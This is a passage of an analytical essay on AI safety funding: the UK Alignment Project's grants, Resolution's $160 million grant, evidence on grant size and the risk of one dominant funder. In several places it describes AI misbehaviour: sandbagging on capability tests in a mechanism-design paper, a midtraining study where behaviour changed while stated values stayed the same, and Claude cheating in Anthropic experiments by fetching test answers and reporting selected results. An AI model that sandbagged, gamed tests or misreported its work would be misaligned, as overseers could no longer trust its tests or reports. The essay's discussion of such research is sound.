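Bengio is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers and founded one of its grantees. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. In a field this small, a funder can reassure rejected applicants by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

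The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris assume instead that people can control an AI through its incentives without understanding how it works inside. They study mechanism design, the theory of setting rules so that people with private information behave as the designer wants. The institute's agenda had pointed applicants to their earlier work, so its search for outsiders seems to have worked in this case.

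Their first paper from the project, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), appeared in September 2026 and analyses sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test. In the paper's model, the best action for people is *θ*, but the AI prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The AI's preferred action leaves people worse off by *b*². The designer tests the AI's capabilities and then decides which actions to permit. The AI can understate its capabilities but cannot overstate them.

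The value of testing then depends on how capability and bias are related:

- If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as someone who knows every system's capability and bias. Strong systems earn more freedom by showing what they can do, and the more biased ones cannot pass the test.
- If more capable systems are more biased, testing is useless. The designer would like to restrict the strongest systems most, but they can fail on purpose and get the freedom meant for weaker ones. The best policy is to give every system the same permissions.

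AI companies already use capability tests to decide how widely to deploy a model, so they may be relying on the assumption this result identifies. If the wider project succeeds, developers could use its rules even after they change how they build AI. But the rules would work only on systems whose choices are coherent enough to resemble the pursuit of stable preferences, and Bergemann and colleagues stress that their examples are highly simplified.

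Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University work on the training process. Many networks can fit the same training data, and engineers cannot predict which one today's methods will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and then try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones.

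Singular learning theory predicts that training is pulled towards simple solutions. If the project succeeds, developers would have some control over that pull, but they would still need to know which solutions are aligned. The project also aims to speed up training and improve performance, so it could help companies build more capable AI even if it fails to give developers this control.

### How many projects share an assumption

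The institute presented these three projects as examples of its range. Other announcements and papers describe eight more. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers four Canadian projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers another two. ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, describes a study of whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The eighth project, published in September, is an experiment on training documents. The table sorts all eleven by what must be true for the work to be useful.

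| Assumption | Funded work | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics can predict what training will produce | Energy Conserving Descent; simulated physics data for studying how networks learn; a model of how training causes misalignment | 3 |
| The right data or corrections can give AI the right aims | Data on honest human preferences; the limits of corrective training; documents about good behaviour | 3 |
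| Incentives can control AI whatever is inside it | Mechanism design; guarantees for groups of AI agents | 2 |
| Tests can reveal rare or hidden failures | Estimates of very small failure rates; models' awareness of tests | 2 |
| AI can be useful with few aims of its own | Scientist AI | 1 |

No single assumption accounts for more than three of the eleven projects, so the sample is much more varied than ARIA's Safeguarded AI. It is probably also more varied than the whole portfolio, because the institute chose three of the projects to show the portfolio off. All but the two projects on incentives are also based on the assumption that the AI systems that matter will be trained neural networks. That assumption looks fairly safe if very capable AI arrives within a few years, but less so if it takes decades.

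The institute risked funding mostly work like its own. Its agenda has many more questions on debate and other forms of scalable oversight than on most other subjects, because its staff and collaborators had worked on them. Two of the advisers UK AISI quotes, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the project for seeking provable guarantees. Still, none of the eleven is mainly about debate, and only a few seek formal guarantees.

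### An early negative result

The Alignment Project partly funded the experiment on training documents, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on many documents describing how it should behave before the usual fine-tuning. They hope the model will apply the principles in situations it hasn't been shown, and the experiment tested whether it does.

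The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships and crews to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, one model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

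Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that figure to 13%. Yet in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change. When the model had read about a rule but seen no examples of it in fine-tuning, it followed the rule 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

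Baines and colleagues caution that they tested public versions of the technique and that AI companies may use better ones. Still, outside attacks like this can stop developers from trusting a method too much. This work also suits a small grant, because a team can refute a general claim with one good counterexample, while establishing a new method requires showing that it works across many cases.

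### What £450,000 can pay for

The average grant is £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60). Some of this may be computing power, since Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists £5 million of Amazon cloud credits among the launch terms. If the £27 million includes those credits, the average cash grant is nearer £370,000.

If a university researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £450,000 pays for two people for two years and leaves £50,000 for other costs. The actual grants vary widely around that amount. The ELLIS Institute's grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, while each Canadian project received 165,000 Canadian dollars (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year.

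A grant of £1 million is often enough to get a clear result from a mathematical model or a test of an existing technique, but it is only enough to start an agenda such as LawZero's. LawZero's researchers can test the checker on small models, but finding out whether Scientist AI is a real alternative to frontier systems would require building a version that costs far more.

The payment terms also favour predictable work. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears after a team reports on its milestones, and it can ask for a partial refund if a project is not completed. A theorist who promises to prove a conjecture and instead disproves it has missed the milestone, even though the result answers the research question. The institute could avoid penalising such results by writing milestones as questions, which a team would complete by finding the answer, whatever it is.

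### Evidence on small and large grants

Studies of ordinary science mostly support spreading money widely. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared Canadian university researchers in three fields. Those with more money published more and received more citations, but not by much, so larger grants generally achieved less per dollar. Researchers whose funding rose did not reliably produce more. The relationship was weak even though funders try to give the most money to the best scientists, which should make large grants look better than they are.

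Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen reviewed 92 papers in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020). Most of the arguments they found favoured wider dispersal, and many of the empirical studies showed constant or falling returns as grants grew. Ryosuke Ohniwa, Kunio Takeyasu and Aiko Hibino (2023) measured new ideas instead of citations, tracking when Japanese life scientists published on emerging topics. Larger grants led to more such work per scientist, but grants below ¥5 million (roughly £25,000) a year produced the most per yen.

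Those grants are tiny compared with the Alignment Project's, which average £225,000 a year if they last two years. The smaller grants also went mostly to people who already had laboratories and university salaries. The evidence therefore supports giving £50,000 to a professor with a good idea more clearly than it supports making 60 grants of £450,000 instead of three of £9 million. Carter Bloch, Jesper Schneider and Thomas Sinkjær (2016) studied much larger awards to Danish centres of excellence and found that performance improved with size up to a peak.

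Defenders of large grants can also object that citations undervalue rare breakthroughs. An idea that transforms a field may count for little more in these studies than a popular review article. Fortin and Currie partly answered this by looking at each researcher's most-cited paper, and again found that larger grants brought no more than proportional gains. But they measured impact over four years, and many important discoveries take longer to be recognised.

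The objection matters because breakthroughs may depend on money differently from ordinary papers. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is small and proportional to *xᵃ*, where *x* is the size of the grant. Splitting one grant into *k* equal ones multiplies the expected number of breakthroughs by

*k*^(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.5, splitting £1.8 million into four grants of £450,000 doubles the expected number. If *a* is 1.5, because the work needs a large team or expensive experiments, the same split halves it. The citation studies suggest that *a* is below 1 for ordinary academic work, and it is probably below 1 for mechanism design too. It could well be above 1 for building something like Scientist AI, so a funder should not choose one grant size for both kinds of work.

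### No promised second stage

If small grants are best for starting agendas, the funder needs a way to expand the agendas that work. The Alignment Project has only loose arrangements for this. Teams can ask for more money but aren't guaranteed it, and the coalition may consider projects above £1 million. Private investors can buy shares in companies with commercial products, but this doesn't help a mathematician or a charity.

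A second round would have offered another route, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* had promised a second round when the institute announced the first grants, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* had given summer 2026 as the expected date.

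Grantees may also find it harder to get advice. The institute offered each team an expert with whom to discuss its work, often monthly, but the project's leaders have left to found Resolution, a large research organisation. Their successors will have to judge requests for more money from teams they did not choose.

The institute could have reserved £7 million of the budget for this stage from the beginning. It could still have made 44 grants of £450,000 and later given five of those teams another £1.4 million each. Sixteen fewer teams would have started, but the rest would have known that more money was available if their work succeeded.

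## Resolution's $160 million grant

In June 2026, the researchers who had run the Alignment Project joined with Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, to pursue several theoretical agendas within a single organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, roughly four times the Alignment Project's total budget.

Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's first name, Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organisation. Two weeks after the launch, he announced that it would change its name to Resolution because a new formal verification start-up was already using Sequent.

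### Several agendas under one roof

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to believe that it will behave as well in the world as it does in tests. Resolution describes two kinds in its launch post. One is a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, which might rule out some bad outcomes. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data.

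Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to produce one. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can. The founders know of no approach that is likely to succeed alone, so they are starting with several.

| Research area | What it might contribute |
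|---|---|
| Learning theory | When in training to intervene, and on what |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for AI systems to supervise stronger ones, including debate |
| Personas | How a model's traits vary together, and whether good ones survive further training |
| Game theory | Which behaviour interacting systems will settle into |
| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how often it will fail in rare ways |
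| Agent foundations | Concepts for reasoning about minds that learn and change themselves |

Irving gave 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, an example of the problems he hopes theory can solve. When he worked at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater might say that the argument was wrong somewhere, but the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

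Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem, and that it could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise them. Several oversight methods could therefore fail together. Learning theory might help by showing which rules of thumb models are likely to learn, and so which misleading arguments they are likely to find.

A handful of research directors, who report to Irving, will lead the areas and have substantial control over direction, hiring and team culture. This gives them some of the freedom of an ARPA programme director, although they run research themselves instead of choosing outside teams.

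### Payment for growth

The grant has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution. The base includes a small budget for regranting (passing money on to other groups). Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if its work went well. It wants 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028. If 60 people cost $500,000 each a year, two years of salaries and overheads would come to $60 million, leaving $48 million of the base for everything else. Resolution could spend much of that on AI models that search for proofs and run experiments. It does not plan any large training runs.

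The $52 million is a form of staged funding, but the conditions concern growth rather than research results. Meeting them would give no evidence about whether the agenda will succeed, because a team with a mistaken theory can hire good people and use up its computing budget as easily as a team with a correct one. The conditions still protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution turns out not to need.

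A research condition would have been harder to write, but Irving's description of success suggests one. He hopes to identify an obstacle to a training method, then show by proof or small experiment that one algorithm overcomes it and another does not. Coefficient Giving could have tied $10 million of the second payment to a prediction of this kind, which outsiders would test on a model Resolution had not used. It could have paid the same amount for a convincing demonstration that a popular method cannot work. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate both kinds of result equally, so this would fit its aims.

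Resolution says it will seek larger sums once it has shown that partly automated research works. Funding may not really depend on research results until then. By that point, dozens of people could depend on the funders' decision, and refusing would be much harder than withholding part of a payment now.

### Whether the agendas need one employer

Resolution argues that ideas from different areas will combine faster in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months, they will do so only six times in three years. For example, learning theory might identify the important controls in training but not how to set them, and scalable oversight might supply the settings. Game theory might show that honest debate is a stable outcome, but that result won't help if ordinary training never reaches it.

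The founders' main evidence is the earlier collaboration between the UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus, when the researchers worked for separate organisations. That collaboration is good evidence that the two areas fit together, but weaker evidence that the researchers need the same employer.

As a rough calculation, suppose six areas each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding alone, and there is a 9% chance that two of them will produce partial results that together make a working method. If separate organisations combined those results in time in only half of cases, the overall chance of some success would be about 30%. A single organisation that always combined them would raise it to 33%. That gain disappears if the single organisation has more than about a 10% risk of a failure that ruins all six areas at once, such as a bad research tool that every team uses or the loss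 of its only funder.

Closer contact can also make researchers agree too soon, as Zollman's simulations showed for hard problems. The directors' autonomy should help with this, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would not move all the money to one area even if time looked very short. He gave three reasons:

- Extra computing power brings diminishing returns within any one area.
- People will probably still disagree about how close superintelligence is a week before someone trains it.
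- Researchers need to know that they won't lose their jobs without warning.

These are sensible reasons, but the directors all report to the person who gave them, and he could change his mind.

Resolution's argument about security is more convincing. AI companies may withhold their newest models from outsiders who cannot protect them, and automated research needs the best models available. If adequate security costs $5 million a year, it takes a tenth of a $50 million budget and all of a $5 million one. But several independent groups could make the same saving by sharing a secure facility. Resolution wants to share its automation tools with other organisations but does not know how this would fit with the security that model access requires.

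The founders also expect to raise money more easily as one large organisation. They are probably right, partly because investigating one $160 million grant takes much less staff time than investigating 160 grants of $1 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. A funder may therefore find one large organisation more convenient even when it isn't better for research.

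Theorists have other places to work. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a separate non-profit whose founders include cryptographers. It hopes to define safety precisely and design systems with provable guarantees, as cryptographers did for secure communication. The Alignment Research Center and Simplex, another theory group, are also expanding. Having several groups is good for the field because they may fail for different reasons, but it makes the case that progress depends on bringing the best theorists together harder to argue.

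### Competing for the same people

Resolution admits that experienced researchers who could help found organisations are already scarce, and that its recruiting may worsen the shortage. It pays well above non-profit and academic norms, though it does not match the shares that AI companies offer.

Suppose Resolution hires 30 senior researchers and makes each 25% more productive. The field gains the equivalent of 7.5 researchers if all 30 come from other safety groups, and 17.5 if ten of them come from outside the field. Irving wants to recruit mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment. A condition that rewarded "hiring success" only for such newcomers would give Resolution a reason to choose them over people who already work in safety.

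At its launch, Resolution did not plan to take on researchers who still needed substantial mentoring, and it worried that this might reduce opportunities for them. But Gillen has since written in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will recruit experienced people first and interns and junior researchers later.

### The bet on automation

Resolution is relying on AI to speed up theoretical work a lot. Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof. A researcher could propose a definition and have AI systems generate conjectures from it, prove some, and find counterexamples to others. Experiments would then provide a second check, since a correct proof about a simple model may not apply to a real one.

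A proof cannot show whether the researcher chose a useful definition. Resolution says that choosing one may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current AI lacks the judgement of the best human researchers. It is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems have no hidden aims, because people may not notice mistakes in work that depends on judgement.

Anthropic's experiments, in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, support both the hope and the worry. The agents' best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But Anthropic found that the agents mostly improved methods researchers already favoured. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), 98% used one published technique. Claude had also cheated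 by taking test answers from a remote server and reporting selected results, so Anthropic had another model check about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

The 98% figure matters for a portfolio because a thousand automated researchers may produce a thousand versions of the same bet. Spending more on computing would not fix that, so Resolution's human directors would have to keep the agendas distinct. Resolution plans to check one model's work with a model from another company, which should catch some errors, but models trained on the same literature may miss the same ones.

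*Alignment is not solved* predicts that automated alignment researchers will emerge through small improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve alongside them. If the models lack research judgement, people could let them try many ideas and ask them to replicate the most interesting results. Irving doubts that this gradual approach will stay safe once models exceed human ability. He argues that a company that makes a mistake in capability training gets a weak model and can try again, but a similar mistake in aligning a superintelligent model might leave nobody able to correct it.

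Irving's own forecast also leaves Resolution little time. His single most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away. Resolution expects to reach its full size in mid-2028, so it could finish hiring just as the period he is worried about begins. A smaller staff may achieve enough before then if automation works. Otherwise, the organisation will probably need one of the later forecasts of superintelligence to be right.

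### The first teams and their doubts

Resolution is about six months old, too young for anyone to judge its research. Its new agent foundations team includes Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and works in MIRI's tradition. The team is studying how minds form concepts and when one agent can trust another, and is looking for better foundations for game theory.

Gillen writes that this work, like most safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is a higher priority. Coefficient Giving's advisers reached a similar view of MIRI's agenda in 2016. The foundation now supports some of the same kind of work through Resolution, while telling the public that transformative AI may be a few years away. This can still make sense as a hedge in case transformative AI arrives later, and such hedging is one advantage of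 letting someone else choose the agendas. But Coefficient Giving should count this team as a bet on long timelines, even though the wider organisation has a plan for short ones.

Gillen had also worried that automating alignment research could help companies build more capable AI, since the same tools might automate any research. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing models and avoid work that improves their general abilities. He adds that joining does not mean endorsing everything else the organisation does. Resolution plans to publish discussions of the disagreement, which would let outsiders see whether its teams can hold different views.

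Resolution withdrew a job offer to another agent foundations researcher because of his political posts and teaching materials. By the researcher's account, Irving feared that academics new to alignment might not want to join, and said he would have done the same over comparable left-wing posts. The researcher objected that work on unsolved problems needs open inquiry. Others replied that an employer can reasonably worry about losing good recruits. The decision would matter less in a field with many employers of this size. If Resolution becomes the main employer of alignment theorists, its hiring rules will affect which ideas get tried.

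### Two signatures and larger cheques

The grant is part of a rapid expansion in Coefficient Giving's funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

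| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Theoretical and automated alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Control of AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Epoch AI | $68m for three years | Public data and analysis on AI progress |
| New institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10m at first | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation approved the grant to Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first talking with him. Resolution's grant took six weeks, which was also quick for such a large sum. If superintelligence is two to three years away, a process as long as ARIA's nine-month contest would take up about 25% to 38% of the time left.

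Deciding quickly can also mean deciding without outside criticism. ARPA-E's directors did no visible harm by overruling reviewers, but they had the reviewers' scores and comments when they decided. Two people at one foundation are likely to share more assumptions than a director and three outside experts. The foundation could get some of the benefit of outside review without much delay by asking two outside critics for written objections within a week and letting the investigator overrule them.

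Coefficient Giving also argues for moving fast because it expects much more philanthropic money to reach the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. A dollar now may therefore be worth more than a dollar in two years. If the new money doesn't arrive, this argument fails, and the foundation will have helped to create several large organisations that only it can afford to fund.

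The foundation has also had success with much smaller bets. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now one of the main training programmes in AI safety. The letter says that many of the foundation's most important grantees did not look important at the start. The $160 million for Resolution would pay for 640 grants of that size. Most would achieve little, but a foundation that makes bigger grants because it has little staff time could easily stop looking for the next MATS.

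### When one funder is wrong

The eleven main AI safety funders gave about $500 million in grants in 2025, according to rough estimates from public information. Coefficient Giving supplied around 70% of that. Its giving may nearly triple in 2026, but its share may fall to a little over half because other donors' giving would grow faster.

A dominant funder's mistakes are hard for anyone else to correct. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agenda. With only one funder, the agenda has a 30% chance of getting nothing. With three independent funders, that chance falls to 2.7%. If the three rely on the same advisers, it stays close to 30%.

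Adding funders also raises the chance that at least one supports something harmful. If each independently has a 5% chance of backing a method that would give developers false confidence, that chance rises from 5% with one funder to 14% with three. Funders should therefore share specific warnings about harm, even if they don't discuss how promising an agenda is until each has decided.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund that pools money from several donors, was paying for technical safety work before Coefficient Giving expanded its own funding. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving described itself as "playing catch-up". It also estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its main partner's marginal grants. Some of the difference comes from constraints on who can give. For example, some conservative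 policy groups would benefit from having conservative donors.

Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want no single donor to provide most of their money, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to encourage this. Resolution began with all its money from one donor. It hopes to find others later, but they will negotiate knowing that Coefficient Giving has already paid. Releasing part of the $52 million only after other funders contributed would have started that search earlier, although it might also have slowed hiring.

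### Spreading the judgement

Funders have several ways to let more people decide. They differ in whether they bring in new money or only new judgement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Main source of money | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution's regranting | Resolution | Coefficient Giving | A small part of $108m |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | Various donors | $6m in 234 grants, 2025 |
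| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several recommenders | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m in 89 grants, 2025 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A very small staff | Several donors | $10m, 2025 |

Regranting is quick because a person who knows a field can make a grant without asking a committee. Manifund, an online platform with public grants, can complete a grant within days. Its average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, which suits an early experiment but would barely pay a researcher for a few months.

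Resolution plans to use its regranting budget for good alignment research elsewhere and for services the whole community depends on. This could help the small groups it competes with for staff and money. But researchers with a rival agenda would have to apply to an organisation that may consider their agenda a mistake. Coefficient Giving could give part of the regranting budget to someone outside Resolution, ideally a critic of its approach.

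The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, in which each recommender estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Software then cycles through the recommenders, each time allocating a small sum to the applicant that recommender thinks would gain most from the next dollar. One recommender's enthusiasm can therefore be enough for a grant, and nobody has to spend money on a group that others have already funded.

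Suppose five recommenders divide $10 million. All of them think group X should get $3 million, but only one sees any value in group Y, and she would give it $5 million. If the fund averages their ideal budgets, as Open Philanthropy's committee did when it supported MIRI, Y gets $1 million. If each recommender instead controls $2 million and the other four have already paid for X, the fifth can give her whole $2 million to Y. Separate budgets are therefore better suited to high-variance bets, but they also give applicants a strong incentive to find and persuade one recommender.

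A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same process and aims to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants. Its first donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. More people will make the decisions, but several apparently separate funds could shrink together if the same few donors lost interest.

Researchers have not compared what these methods produce with what a single investigator would have chosen. The best evidence that independence helps is Coefficient Giving's admission that another fund acted first on technical safety. This is only one case, but it is more credible because it comes from the funder that was late. In a better test, several funds would score the same proposals separately before learning each other's decisions. Evaluators could then see how often the funds disagreed, and later compare the projects that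 only one fund had supported.

### Money from the AI companies

The next large donors may owe their wealth to the companies whose systems safety researchers study. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public. Only some of that money would go to safety.

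Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. One per cent of the founders' pledge would match what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and global health and animal welfare charities also hope for their support.

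Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and that its value depends on the share price. Anthropic will match employees' donations by as much as three to one, so staff could direct very large sums. But if the share price halved, the fund, the pledge and the employees' gifts would all lose half their value, so an organisation that had planned around all three would effectively be relying on one donor.

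The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the same exposure. It may give around $250 million to AI-related causes in 2026, although its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies it scrutinizes. This is a particular problem for Resolution, whose founders stayed outside the companies partly because "We might need to yell". If its researchers found that nobody could yet align superintelligence, and governments responded by slowing development, donors who still held AI shares could lose a lot of money. Those donors might support the research anyway, but this would be easier to believe if they first sold the shares and gave the proceeds, for several years at a time, to a fund whose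 grantmakers own no stock in AI companies.
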